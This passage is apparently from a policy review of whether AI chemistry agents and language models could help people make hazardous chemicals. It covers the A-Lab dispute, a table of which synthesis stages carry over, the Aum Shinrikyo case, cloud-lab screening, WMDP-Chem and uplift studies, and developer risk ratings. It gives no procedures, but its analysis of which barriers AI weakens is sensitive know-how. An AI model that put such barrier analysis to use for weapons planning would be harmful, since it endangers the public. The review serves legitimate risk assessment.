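Qiu and colleagues have so far mainly tested the simulator. They checked 52 newly generated combinations of processes and compared six pairs of worlds that differed in a single law. One agent also completed a full experiment in a combination outside the reference examples. The work does not cover comparisons between agents or whether skill in the simulator carries over to a physical laboratory. There are therefore no model scores yet to show how well agents cope with chemistry they cannot have memorised.

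### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

The best-known claim of success with unfamiliar chemistry came from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make inorganic solids. The system used databases, procedures extracted from published papers and machine learning, but it was not a language-model agent like ChemCrow. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that it made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, and 43 with some human intervention.

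The A-Lab's automated system made materials and then checked by powder X-ray diffraction whether each synthesis had worked. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives each sample a pattern of peaks. An algorithm compared this pattern with the one expected for the target and changed the conditions if the synthesis had failed.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. They judged that the system had misidentified most of them, and that the few it had identified correctly were already known. They still praised the robots and the planning, and were impressed that a full cycle of synthesis and analysis could run without people.

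One common problem was that the predictions assumed each element occupies its own set of positions in a crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random. The ordered version would be a new material, but the disordered version may have been known for years. The two can have very similar X-ray patterns, especially if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

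They also criticise the reasoning behind such identifications. A system that looks only for signs of its target may find them even when something else explains the data better. A chemist who combines three elements hoping to make a compound of all three should first check whether simpler known compounds, or leftover starting materials, would produce the same pattern. Even a very good match with the target does not prove its presence, because different structures can give the same pattern.

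Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended the identifications in December 2023 with additional data. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", meaning a more careful fit of a structure to the X-ray pattern. He wrote that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accept that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the remaining 40 successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, and outside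 reviewers checked this work. If the removed compound also comes off the list of targets, the success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

The correction therefore withdraws the claim that the materials were new to science but keeps most of the identifications. Leeman and colleagues had rejected the vast majority of those identifications, so the dispute remains. Part of it may be about what counts as making the target when diffraction can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Measurements with other techniques could settle some of these cases.

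The correction came more than two years after the original article, and the critics needed the published data and specialist knowledge to find the problems. Most demonstrations of chemistry agents attract much less scrutiny. A similar error in a language model's work might be harder to spot, because the model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong identification, as the unaided GPT-4 did in ChemCrow's evaluation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act in digital and physical settings, treats the A-Lab as evidence that the parts of an autonomous laboratory can work together, but does not rely on the A-Lab's count of new materials.

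## Which parts of the work carry over to hazardous compounds?

Agents do some kinds of harmless chemistry far better than others, so each stage of the work has to be judged separately. Success at a stage of a benign synthesis is stronger evidence about hazardous chemistry if the agent did the work itself and if the work would be the same for a hazardous compound. Agents calculate volumes themselves, and the arithmetic is the same for a hazardous compound. Obtaining materials meets neither condition, because people stocked the laboratories that Coscientist and ChemCrow used, and suppliers treat controlled substances differently from ordinary ones.

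The strengths in the last column are judgments, not measurements:

| Stage | What the agents showed | What differs for hazardous compounds | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Found and followed published procedures for common compounds | Fewer procedures, and less reliable ones | Strong for the skill, weaker for the result |
| Calculating quantities | Worked out volumes and proportions | Nothing important | Strong |
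| Planning a route | Found short routes to known compounds, did worse on harder targets | Fewer examples to learn from, fewer advanced materials for sale | Moderate |
| Obtaining materials | Nothing | Licences, customer checks, export controls | None |
| Programming the robot | Wrote and corrected code, later for hundreds of operations | Little in the code, more in the equipment | Strong |
| Running the reaction | Mostly small, single-step reactions | Containment and toxic exposure | Weak |
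| Purifying the product | Very little | More handling of a dangerous substance | Very weak |
| Reading instrument data | Identified colours and, in a later system, a dye | Restricted reference samples | Fairly strong |
| Learning from failure | Improved conditions over repeated trials, rarely repaired a failed reaction | A failure may injure someone | Weak |
| Scaling up, storing, delivering | Nothing | Separate engineering problems | None |

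### The skills that carry over most

A program for a liquid handler consists of positions, volumes and timings, whatever liquid is in the wells. The arithmetic for converting a desired proportion into a volume is also the same. An agent that can write the program and do the arithmetic for a harmless reaction can almost certainly do both for a hazardous one, unless the model refuses or the software blocks it.

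Instruments also work the same way whether or not a compound is legally restricted. The inference is a little weaker here because people interpreted the results of the best-known syntheses. The strongest evidence comes from the later dye experiment, in which three chemists confirmed the agent's identification of the product. Misidentifying a toxic compound is also more dangerous, since the person handling it may take the wrong precautions.

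An agent can search the literature on any subject, including hazardous compounds, but it can only find what somebody has published. Public sources cover Coscientist's coupling reactions well. The same search on a poorly covered subject would return poor material, and the agent might not notice.

These skills are also the easiest to get without an agent, so the fact that they carry over well to hazardous compounds matters mainly to people with no training.

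### Planning a route

Route planning carries over in part. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), which records a session of its working group on AI, describes a master's thesis by Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology. She had six route-planning programs propose ways to make two precursors listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules, to find out what non-state groups could make with AI planning tools and a simple laboratory. The programs produced 34 routes, which she assessed for feasibility, safety, cost and required skill.

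Steinöcker then tried two routes for each precursor in the laboratory. Some reactions gave the intended product, while others failed because the result was not reproducible, the technical standard was too low or the program's suggestion was wrong. She noted that several of the 34 routes might need only basic laboratory skills, but that many involved hazardous chemicals.

The experiment supports the view that planning software still works when a compound is on a control list, but it is limited evidence for anything more. Steinöcker picked small molecules that were relatively easy to make, tried only four routes and stopped at precursors. A person with chemical training also chose among the proposals, a step that an agent or an untrained user would have to manage alone.

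The ability to choose a target compound is even easier to overrate. In 2022, researchers investigating misuse had a drug-design model propose thousands of possibly toxic compounds within hours. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Peter Bergen stresses the word "potential" and cites Audrey Kurth Cronin's point that a list of molecules does not show that anyone could make them, or that they would be stable and effective. Pharmaceutical companies generate candidates in the same way and find very few worth producing.

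### Restricted materials

Benign experiments give no evidence about whether an agent could obtain controlled materials, because they didn't require any. Even an agent that ordered every ingredient for Coscientist's coupling reactions would not have shown that it could get past a licence requirement.

The controls also make the chemistry harder. Where the law restricts late-stage intermediates comparable to the one in ChemCrow's atorvastatin plan, the maker has to start from earlier materials and run more reactions, each of which can fail. An agent's success with purchased intermediates therefore overstates what it could do without them.

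Planning tools run into this barrier, but they might also weaken it. At the same meeting, members of the OPCW group noted that the tools could help identify routes that avoid the usual precursors or listed compounds. The group wants inspectors to use the tools to find these gaps in the treaty's lists before anyone else does. A proposed route may not work, as Steinöcker's failures show.

### Containment and exposure

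Coscientist and ChemCrow made compounds that chemists can handle with ordinary precautions. Highly toxic compounds require specialised containment, protective equipment and people trained to use both. The benign experiments did not test whether an agent could specify these safeguards correctly or notice that they had failed.

Automation could reduce people's exposure to a hazardous compound, but somebody still has to load, clean and repair the robot and remove the product. The robots in benign experiments drop objects and lose samples, which causes a short delay when the sample is a dye. With a dangerous compound, the same mishap could end the work and injure whoever came to fix it. The OPCW working group agreed in September 2025 that, for reasons of economics, safety and scale, making and handling toxic chemicals still requires substantial human intervention and expertise, and concluded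 that this limits the immediate risk of misuse.

### Unreliable procedures and fewer chances to learn

Published chemistry covers some areas far more than others. Alampara and colleagues found that the largest dataset in ChemPile, a large collection of chemistry text for training models, was about three million times the size of the smallest. Training on such material gives a model many examples of common reactions and very few of rare ones. Openly published procedures for dangerous compounds are likely to be scarce, because journals, authorities and chemists all have reasons to leave details out.

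Thin coverage also means fewer corrections. When thousands of chemists use a procedure, somebody reports a wrong step or an overstated yield, but errors may remain indefinitely in a procedure that few people can legally try. An agent that copies those errors will fail, and searching further may only turn up more copies of the same mistake.

An agent can make up for poor instructions by trial and error, but this suits harmless compounds much better than dangerous ones, because each experiment with a dangerous compound carries a risk. Coscientist had up to 20 turns in its optimisation game, and the agent that cleared dye from water improved over 15 rounds. Even a small risk per trial adds up over that many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each trial with a toxic compound had a 2% chance of a serious accident. The chance of completing 20 trials without one would be 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so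 about one programme in three would have an accident before it finished.

### Scale, storage and delivery

Coscientist's and ChemCrow's robot runs produced very small amounts, and chemistry that works at this scale may not work at a larger one. A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the surface, so it has a tenth as much surface per litre through which to lose heat. Mixing also becomes less even. Chemical engineers spend much of their time on such problems, which small experiments barely reveal.

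Alampara and colleagues describe a related difficulty for AI. More unrecorded variables affect the result as chemistry moves from single molecules to practical equipment, and nobody can simulate a full industrial reactor atom by atom. A model that predicts small reactions well may therefore have little basis for predicting larger ones. How much protection this gives depends on the compound, because the amount that can do harm varies enormously between substances.

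Storage and delivery come after synthesis, and Coscientist and ChemCrow attempted neither. A stored product may decompose, damage its container or leak. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology cites the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism as saying that a non-state group needs a means of delivery as well as the chemical agent and the know-how. These are separate engineering problems, and making a painkiller or an insect repellent doesn't show whether the systems could help solve them.

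### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, made the best-documented attempt by a non-state group to produce chemical weapons. It recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. The cult released a nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of a study by the Center for a New American Security. Bergen counts 13 deaths in Tokyo.

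The standard policy history is the second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on insiders' accounts to examine the cult's attempts to make chemical and biological agents and the difficulties it met. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) also treats the programme as a complex engineering project that required more than knowledge of the chemistry. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes the limited death toll in Tokyo partly to the product being contaminated and too dilute to kill on a massive scale.

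The policy histories differ, though. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the CNAS study, considered chemical weapons more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. He said growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". His team found that the cult could buy the equipment and materials for a pure product on the open market. It still failed to produce one for the Tokyo attack, so access to these was evidently not enough.

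The cult's leading biologist was a virologist who, according to CNAS, was not well versed in producing dangerous strains of bacteria. His skill did not carry over to a neighbouring field, and an agent that is good at one kind of synthesis may likewise be poor at another.

Some of Aum's problems had nothing to do with science. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The police pursued the group half-heartedly, but their occasional actions led it to suspend its weapons programmes several times. An AI agent would not have removed either problem, and a persuasive but wrong report from one might have made the exaggeration worse.

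Aum's chemists could already read papers and calculate quantities, the tasks the 2023 agents did best, so an agent with those skills would probably have added little. Help with purification and troubleshooting might have mattered more, but agents have shown the least ability at these stages. The case provides much less evidence about a small group without chemists, which would have needed different help from an agent.

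It also dates from before the Convention came into force in 1997, so the cult's easy purchase of materials is weak evidence of how easy they are to buy today. The cult killed people despite its production difficulties, so doubts about whether an AI agent could make a high-quality product are only partly reassuring.

The later case of Islamic State weakens the idea that Aum was merely unlucky. Bergen notes that Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City. Between 2015 and 2017, it produced a blister agent, but only at low concentrations compared with those used in the First World War. It had money, territory and recruits, but still did not build an effective programme. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such attempts fail, and the histories omit programmes that the authorities stopped early or never discovered.

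### Automated laboratories and tacit knowledge

The OPCW working group's final report, published in March 2026, considers whether automation could remove the practical barriers that such groups faced. The working group found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but that commercial platforms, modular equipment and AI control software were making them easier to run.

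The report's main concern is that software is taking over parts of route planning, the choice of conditions and repeated optimisation, all of which used to depend on a chemist's experience. Agents with more autonomy can also pursue a broad goal for a long time and try several approaches in parallel. The group concludes that reduced reliance on tacit expertise, together with remote and autonomous experiments, "may challenge traditional approaches to Convention compliance".

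Inspectors and police may lose familiar warning signs. Authorities have traditionally watched for purchases of particular chemicals and equipment. If a customer orders an experiment from a remote laboratory, the laboratory buys these instead, so monitoring purchases gives only a partial picture. The working group therefore recommends that the OPCW follow the technology systematically, run exercises based on real uses, and develop indicators of misuse that include patterns of activity on digital platforms.

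These findings come from expert discussion and a literature review, not from experiments on whether automation makes up for missing experience. The report bases its remarks on "deskilling" partly on assessments of chemical engineering and synthetic biology, and it uses words such as "may" and "could" throughout. The findings are compatible with the group's view, six months earlier, that toxic chemistry still needs substantial human expertise, because that view concerns present practice while the findings mostly concern the direction of change. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides presenting the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif advise that AI "should augment expertise, not replace it". This is a recommendation about how to use AI, not a prediction of what it will be able to replace.

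On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American firm that the group heard about, reduces the need for experience by using software that guides staff, including non-experts, step by step through making medicines. It prepares kits of pre-measured materials and is developing cameras that check whether the user has picked up the right item. A six-month pilot of the final preparation of medicines delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. When the group discussed the system's potential for misuse, members noted that it makes synthesis more approachable but that the initial design still requires expertise. The process relied on the tacit knowledge of the company's specialists, who had worked it out in advance, instead of the operator's, so a malicious group would need a designer of its own.

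In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They infer that people can put into words much of the knowledge such projects need, and that language models can therefore supply it.

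The case is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes do difficult chemistry without a professional laboratory. But the person in this case did it before current language models existed, so it also shows that written sources could be enough. Brent and McKelvey chose a success and Aum's historians chose a troubled programme, and we can't tell from either example how often an untrained person would succeed.

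The best examples for the opposing view come from biology. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory steps that are not hard to understand but require dozens of small judgments learned through repetition and mentoring. Someone working alone may take weeks to learn why a culture failed. If Danzig is right that chemistry depends less on this tacit knowledge than bacteriology does, the need for it is a weaker barrier to chemical misuse than to biological misuse. It is still a barrier in purification and scale-up, where written procedures leave the most to the chemist's judgment.

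### Screening at cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory could weaken several barriers at once, since it has equipment, trained staff and a stock of materials. Its main protection against misuse is the provider's screening. The OPCW report discusses measures such as checking users, keeping logs, controlling job submission, knowing the relevant control lists and having internal processes to identify suspicious requests.

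Coscientist's run at Emerald Cloud Lab provides no evidence about how well such screening works, because a harmless job from a known university should pass whether the screening is excellent or absent. Testing it would require submitting requests that the provider ought to reject, with its management's agreement and in a form that could do no harm if they got through.

The law around these laboratories is also unsettled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes them as a new kind of business that poses challenges for export controls. According to the OPCW report's summary of that work, a single job may transfer both materials and technical knowledge, while the customer works entirely through a digital interface. SIPRI considers awareness among those involved essential, which implies that some providers may not yet know which rules apply to them.

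How much this matters today depends partly on how many such laboratories exist. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people concerned about biological risks should stay evidence-based and avoid "crying wolf". Governments can supervise a few providers more easily than many, and each provider has more to lose from a scandal when there are few. That advantage would shrink if automated laboratories became cheap enough for many firms to run, or for a malicious group to own one and do no screening.

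Alampara and colleagues also warn that outsiders could break into an automated laboratory's computers. Customer checks would do little to stop them, because intruders don't apply as customers. AI agents have recently broken into outside organisations during security evaluations, which makes this danger less remote than it was in 2023. However, an intruder would still not have physical possession of whatever the laboratory made.

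### Whether controlled materials are barrier enough

Many specialists regard physical constraints as the main protection. GNET lists specialised expertise, controlled substances and properly equipped facilities as requirements, and cites a UN research institute as saying that organisations normally keep hazardous materials in regulated, physically protected environments. On this view, an agent's plan cannot produce a hazardous compound without the materials, however good the plan is.

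Alampara and colleagues accept that these obstacles limit the present risk but reject them as a reason for complacency. A model that lowers the technical barriers even slightly could still make malicious people more effective, they argue, and they cite a test in which real-world checks proved possible to get past. The dispute turns on how the barriers combine. If a project needs a workable plan, materials and successful production, and these are independent, then:

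chance of success = chance of a plan × chance of materials × chance of production

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of getting a workable plan is 50%, of obtaining the materials 2%, and of carrying out production 20%. The project would then succeed once in 500 attempts (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.002). If an agent made a workable plan certain, that would rise to one in 250, and if automation also doubled the chance of production, to one in 125. Materials would still be the main barrier, but the risk would have quadrupled, because doubling any one factor doubles the product however small the others are.

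The same arithmetic supports the case for controlling materials. Cutting the chance of obtaining them from 2% to 1% would cancel the effect of the better plan, and a control that never failed would make improvements in planning irrelevant. Authorities can also tighten material controls without predicting what the next model can do.

The calculation's weak point is that it treats access to materials and the ability to plan a synthesis as independent. People with legal access to restricted materials often work in chemistry and already know how to plan a synthesis, so an agent's plans would add little, while the people who would gain most from the plans usually lack the materials. Multiplying average chances can therefore overstate the effect of better planning. The greatest concern would be someone in between, such as an employee with access to materials but little chemical training, because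 the agent would supply the planning ability they lack.

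## What have direct tests of hazardous chemistry found?

Researchers can test some parts of hazardous chemistry without making anything. They can give a model multiple-choice questions, send it requests it should refuse, or compare people who plan with an AI system with people who plan without one. These tests measure some of what researchers would otherwise have to guess from benign syntheses, but they only cover work done on paper.

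### Knowledge

The usual test of hazardous chemistry knowledge is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with parts on biology and cybersecurity. The first version had 4,157 questions across the three parts. Later papers use 3,668, of which 408 concern chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

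Publishing dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm, so the question writers chose knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed sensitive. A WMDP score is thus a proxy for hazardous knowledge, which is only part of the ability to make a hazardous compound.

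Li, Pan and colleagues tested the first of these links in biology, but not in chemistry, using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two open models, whose files anyone can download, scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones.

GPT-4, the model behind both 2023 agents, scored 69% on WMDP-Chem, according to *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents*. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open models. The most recent figures come from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Reflection compares its open model Beam with competitors. Those scores range from 58.6% to 78.2%.

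| Model | WMDP-Chem score | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* |
| Code World Model | 64.6% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
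| Beam | 62.4% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.5% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

With 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the last three models are effectively tied. Comparisons between reports are even less precise. Reflection's software recorded which of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first, so the scores may understate how well the models would do with reasoning.

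Guessing also inflates the scores. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, the share it knows is:

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, GPT-4's knowledge covered 59% of the answers and GLM-5.3's covers 71%. That gain is modest for a period of more than three years in which the same kinds of model improved greatly at other tasks. The different scoring methods may explain part of it.

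*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay on AI and chemical weapons, cites an expert baseline of 43.3% for this test, which offers four answers per question. GPT-4 already scored well above that. But without tools, GPT-4 got the synthesis of ibuprofen, a common painkiller, wrong in Coscientist's search test, and it proposed a route to Takemoto's catalyst that did not lead to it. A high score on the multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that a model can plan a synthesis.

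Li, Pan and colleagues wrote that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high-scoring one is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The test is therefore better for clearing weak models than for identifying dangerous ones. It has become less useful for that purpose, since every model in Reflection's comparison scores at least twice as high as random guessing would.

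### Accuracy and willingness

Han, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ChemSafetyBench*, tested knowledge on a much larger scale and added requests that a model should refuse. Their benchmark has more than 30,000 prompts about some 1,700 substances, most of them from official lists of controlled or dangerous chemicals. In its three tasks, the model is asked to answer a yes-or-no question about a substance's properties, judge whether a particular use is acceptable, or describe a single-step synthesis.

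About a quarter of the synthesis requests (26%) concern safe chemicals. The eleven-prompt Coscientist study had no such comparison.

The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. On the yes-or-no tasks, even GPT-4o did little better than chance. Han and colleagues attributed the surprisingly high score of Vicuna, an older open model, to a bias in how it guessed. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. On a balanced set of questions, a model that always answers "yes", regardless of the question, is right in 50% of its "yes" answers and finds 100% of the true "yes" cases. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

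The poor results seem to conflict with GPT-4's 69% on WMDP-Chem, most likely because the questions differ. Experts wrote the WMDP questions about topics they considered important, while *ChemSafetyBench* fills templates with the names of many substances, some obscure. Han and colleagues found that language models break such names into fragments of only four to six characters, which may hide the chemical meaning. They also suspect that formal chemical names are rare in training data. A model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry is therefore probably uneven, like its knowledge of ordinary chemistry, so a single percentage cannot describe it.

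GPT-4o improved when the team gave it a web search and had it reason step by step, so the scores of models tested alone may understate what an agent could do.

The synthesis results are harder to use. GPT-4o graded the quality of each answer, and also its safety after a hazard database had classified the chemicals mentioned. In grading quality, GPT-4o may therefore have rewarded fluency over correct chemistry, as EvaluatorGPT did. The task also covers only single reactions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would very likely know more. Developers have also changed how models respond to such requests.

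Wrong answers can endanger honest users. A person who asks whether a pesticide is harmful and is wrongly told that it is safe may be poisoned.

### Whether ordinary chemistry scores predict hazardous ones

If models that do well at ordinary chemistry also do well at hazardous chemistry, assessors could use harmless tests to estimate dangerous knowledge. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because larger and better-trained models tend to improve on nearly every written test, from law to physics. These tests all depend on reading carefully, remembering facts and reasoning.

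A simple model shows how much this shared ability can produce. Suppose that two tests, A and B, have nothing in common except that both depend on general ability, g. The correlation between them is then:

correlation of A and B = (correlation of A with g) × (correlation of B with g)

A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it does not help at all. If both written tests have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and share nothing else, their correlation with each other is 0.81. If laboratory success has a correlation of only 0.3 with general ability, and also shares nothing else with the tests, its correlation with each test is 0.27. Two written tests can therefore correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with practical skill.

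*Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores for four models on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, both of which cover hazardous knowledge. The models rank in the same order on both parts, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87. With only four models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to nearly 1, so the data are compatible with almost any relation. These scores also don't compare hazardous chemistry with ordinary chemistry. GLM-5.3 led both the *Crucible* benchmark of ordinary chemistry and Reflection's WMDP-Chem comparison, which fits the idea that the two draw on a shared ability, but this is a single case.

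Safeguards can lower a system's score on hazardous chemistry without lowering its score on general knowledge. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* describes SciGuard, an agent that runs on GPT-4 with added safety measures. For the WMDP test, the developers told SciGuard to answer at random whenever a question might involve harmful information. It scored 43%, compared with GPT-4's 69%, but the two scored about the same on a sample from MMLU, a test of general knowledge (85.5% for SciGuard and 83.5% for GPT-4). If SciGuard guessed on a share x of the chemistry questions and otherwise did as well as GPT-4, then 0.69(1 − x) + 0.25x = 0.43, which makes x about 59%. Since GPT-4 still had the knowledge, the lower score shows that SciGuard often followed the instruction, and it measures willingness to answer at least as much as ability.

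Developers can also try to remove knowledge from the model itself, which is called unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues did this for biology and cybersecurity. The biology score of one open model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. The general score therefore would not have predicted the new biology score. However, the method also removed a good deal of introductory virology.

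They did not attempt the same in chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. This suggests that they expected hazardous chemical knowledge to be hard to separate from ordinary chemical knowledge. Consistent with this, a January 2026 study found that the ability a model gains on harmless chemistry can carry over to hazardous chemistry.

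This evidence suggests that a model that does well on difficult ordinary chemistry probably also knows a good deal of hazardous chemistry, unless someone has deliberately removed that knowledge. The scores cover only written chemistry, not running a reaction, purifying a product or fixing a failure.

### Uplift to people planning on paper

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured uplift by comparing people with and without access to a model that Amazon had not yet released. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Of the 527 participants, 137 worked on chemistry. They had all completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had finished a degree in it.

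The participants wrote plans for hypothetical projects in which synthesis was only one stage. The study divided them into three groups:

| Group | Chemistry participants | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Planned with an ordinary search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control | 47 | Planned with an ordinary search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment | 45 | Planned with the model | Did not take part |

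Comparing the treatment group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans shows whether the model helps people write a new plan. Comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps them improve an existing one. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale and appeared in both comparisons. The model did not provide material uplift in chemistry. It did not improve the science, and its help with revising the practical side of people's plans fell short of the threshold. Only the radiological plans met the threshold. After Amazon added safeguards, a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

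The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction. In chemistry, 69% of the ratings put it at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD, yet the participants who used the model did not produce better plans. The other participants may have found equally good information with the search engine, or those with the model may not have known how to use its advice. In either case, the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of how much it helps.

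The negative result does not rule out a substantial effect. The size requirement means a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of success, which is demanding when success is rare. The experts' lowest average estimate of success for model-assisted chemical plans was 11%. If the comparable estimate for unaided plans had been 2%, the model would have raised the chance of success more than fivefold, and the study would still have recorded no material uplift. Requiring the improvement in both comparisons makes false alarms less likely but also makes a real effect easier to miss.

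Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict whether the plans would work. They had to estimate how tacit knowledge, hidden variables and ordinary mistakes would affect the outcome.

### What developers have concluded

Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their conclusions look alike at first, but they answer different questions:

| Developer | Model | Conclusion | Standard |
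|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Could it help a novice cause severe harm? |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family, July 2026 | Treated as High | The same category |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Reached the threshold for non-novel weapons, not for novel ones | Does it help with known weapons, or with new ones? |
| Reflection | Beam, late 2026 | Limited | Does it add to the risk from existing open models? |

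OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published in July 2025, first explained the company's rating for an agent that could browse the web, run code and use outside services. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered additional safeguards. The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", the threshold for that rating, and called its decision precautionary. The rating therefore does not show that the model had this ability.

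A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. This suggests the rating no longer distinguishes OpenAI's strongest models from its smaller ones.

Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 is more specific because it distinguishes novel from non-novel weapons. Non-novel weapons are already known, so help with them may consist largely of finding, explaining and adapting existing knowledge, which resembles what agents do well in benign chemistry. Help with a novel weapon would require the model to contribute new science, and agents have a much weaker record with unfamiliar chemistry. The distinction also depends on how Anthropic defines it, and the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes.

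According to Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), Anthropic also told investors in its October share filing that its most capable models had shown abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical, biological or other weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such filings, so the statement adds little to the assessment of Opus 5.5.

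Reflection rates a model's risk as Limited if releasing the model would not materially change the situation compared with similar open models. Beam's WMDP-Chem score was well below those of the leading models, so its Limited rating follows from this standard. But a highly capable model could receive the same rating if its competitors were equally capable. If every developer used this standard, models could become much more capable through a series of small increases that were each rated Limited.

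### How much of this evidence is chemical

Most of the published testing behind these decisions concerns biology. Reflection describes eight biological tests, which cover laboratory knowledge, DNA design and refusals, and include a trial with people. For chemistry, it describes WMDP-Chem and refers to an outside evaluation.

The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also covers biological requests. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. OpenAI has since released a system card for GPT-6.2. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes 16 pages of it that deal with biology. One test checks whether the model can predict the results of 21 unpublished biological experiments. In another, the model works through a simulated laboratory task with harmless organisms in place of dangerous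 ones. Turner set out to write about biology, so his account doesn't show how much chemistry the rest of the card contains.

The wording of the categories can hide this imbalance. OpenAI's category covers biology and chemistry, but the High threshold it quoted in 2025 mentions only biological harm. A model can likewise reach a threshold for "chemical or biological" weapons on biological evidence alone. Such a rating is a good reason for safeguards in both fields, but it does not measure ability in chemistry.

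### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

*Mind the Chemical Gap* criticizes AI developers for assuming that chemical risk is similar to the biological risk they have learned to measure in detail. The essay argues that chemical and biological weapons need different materials, production methods and supply chains. A warning threshold based on biological tests might therefore miss a rise in a model's chemical ability.

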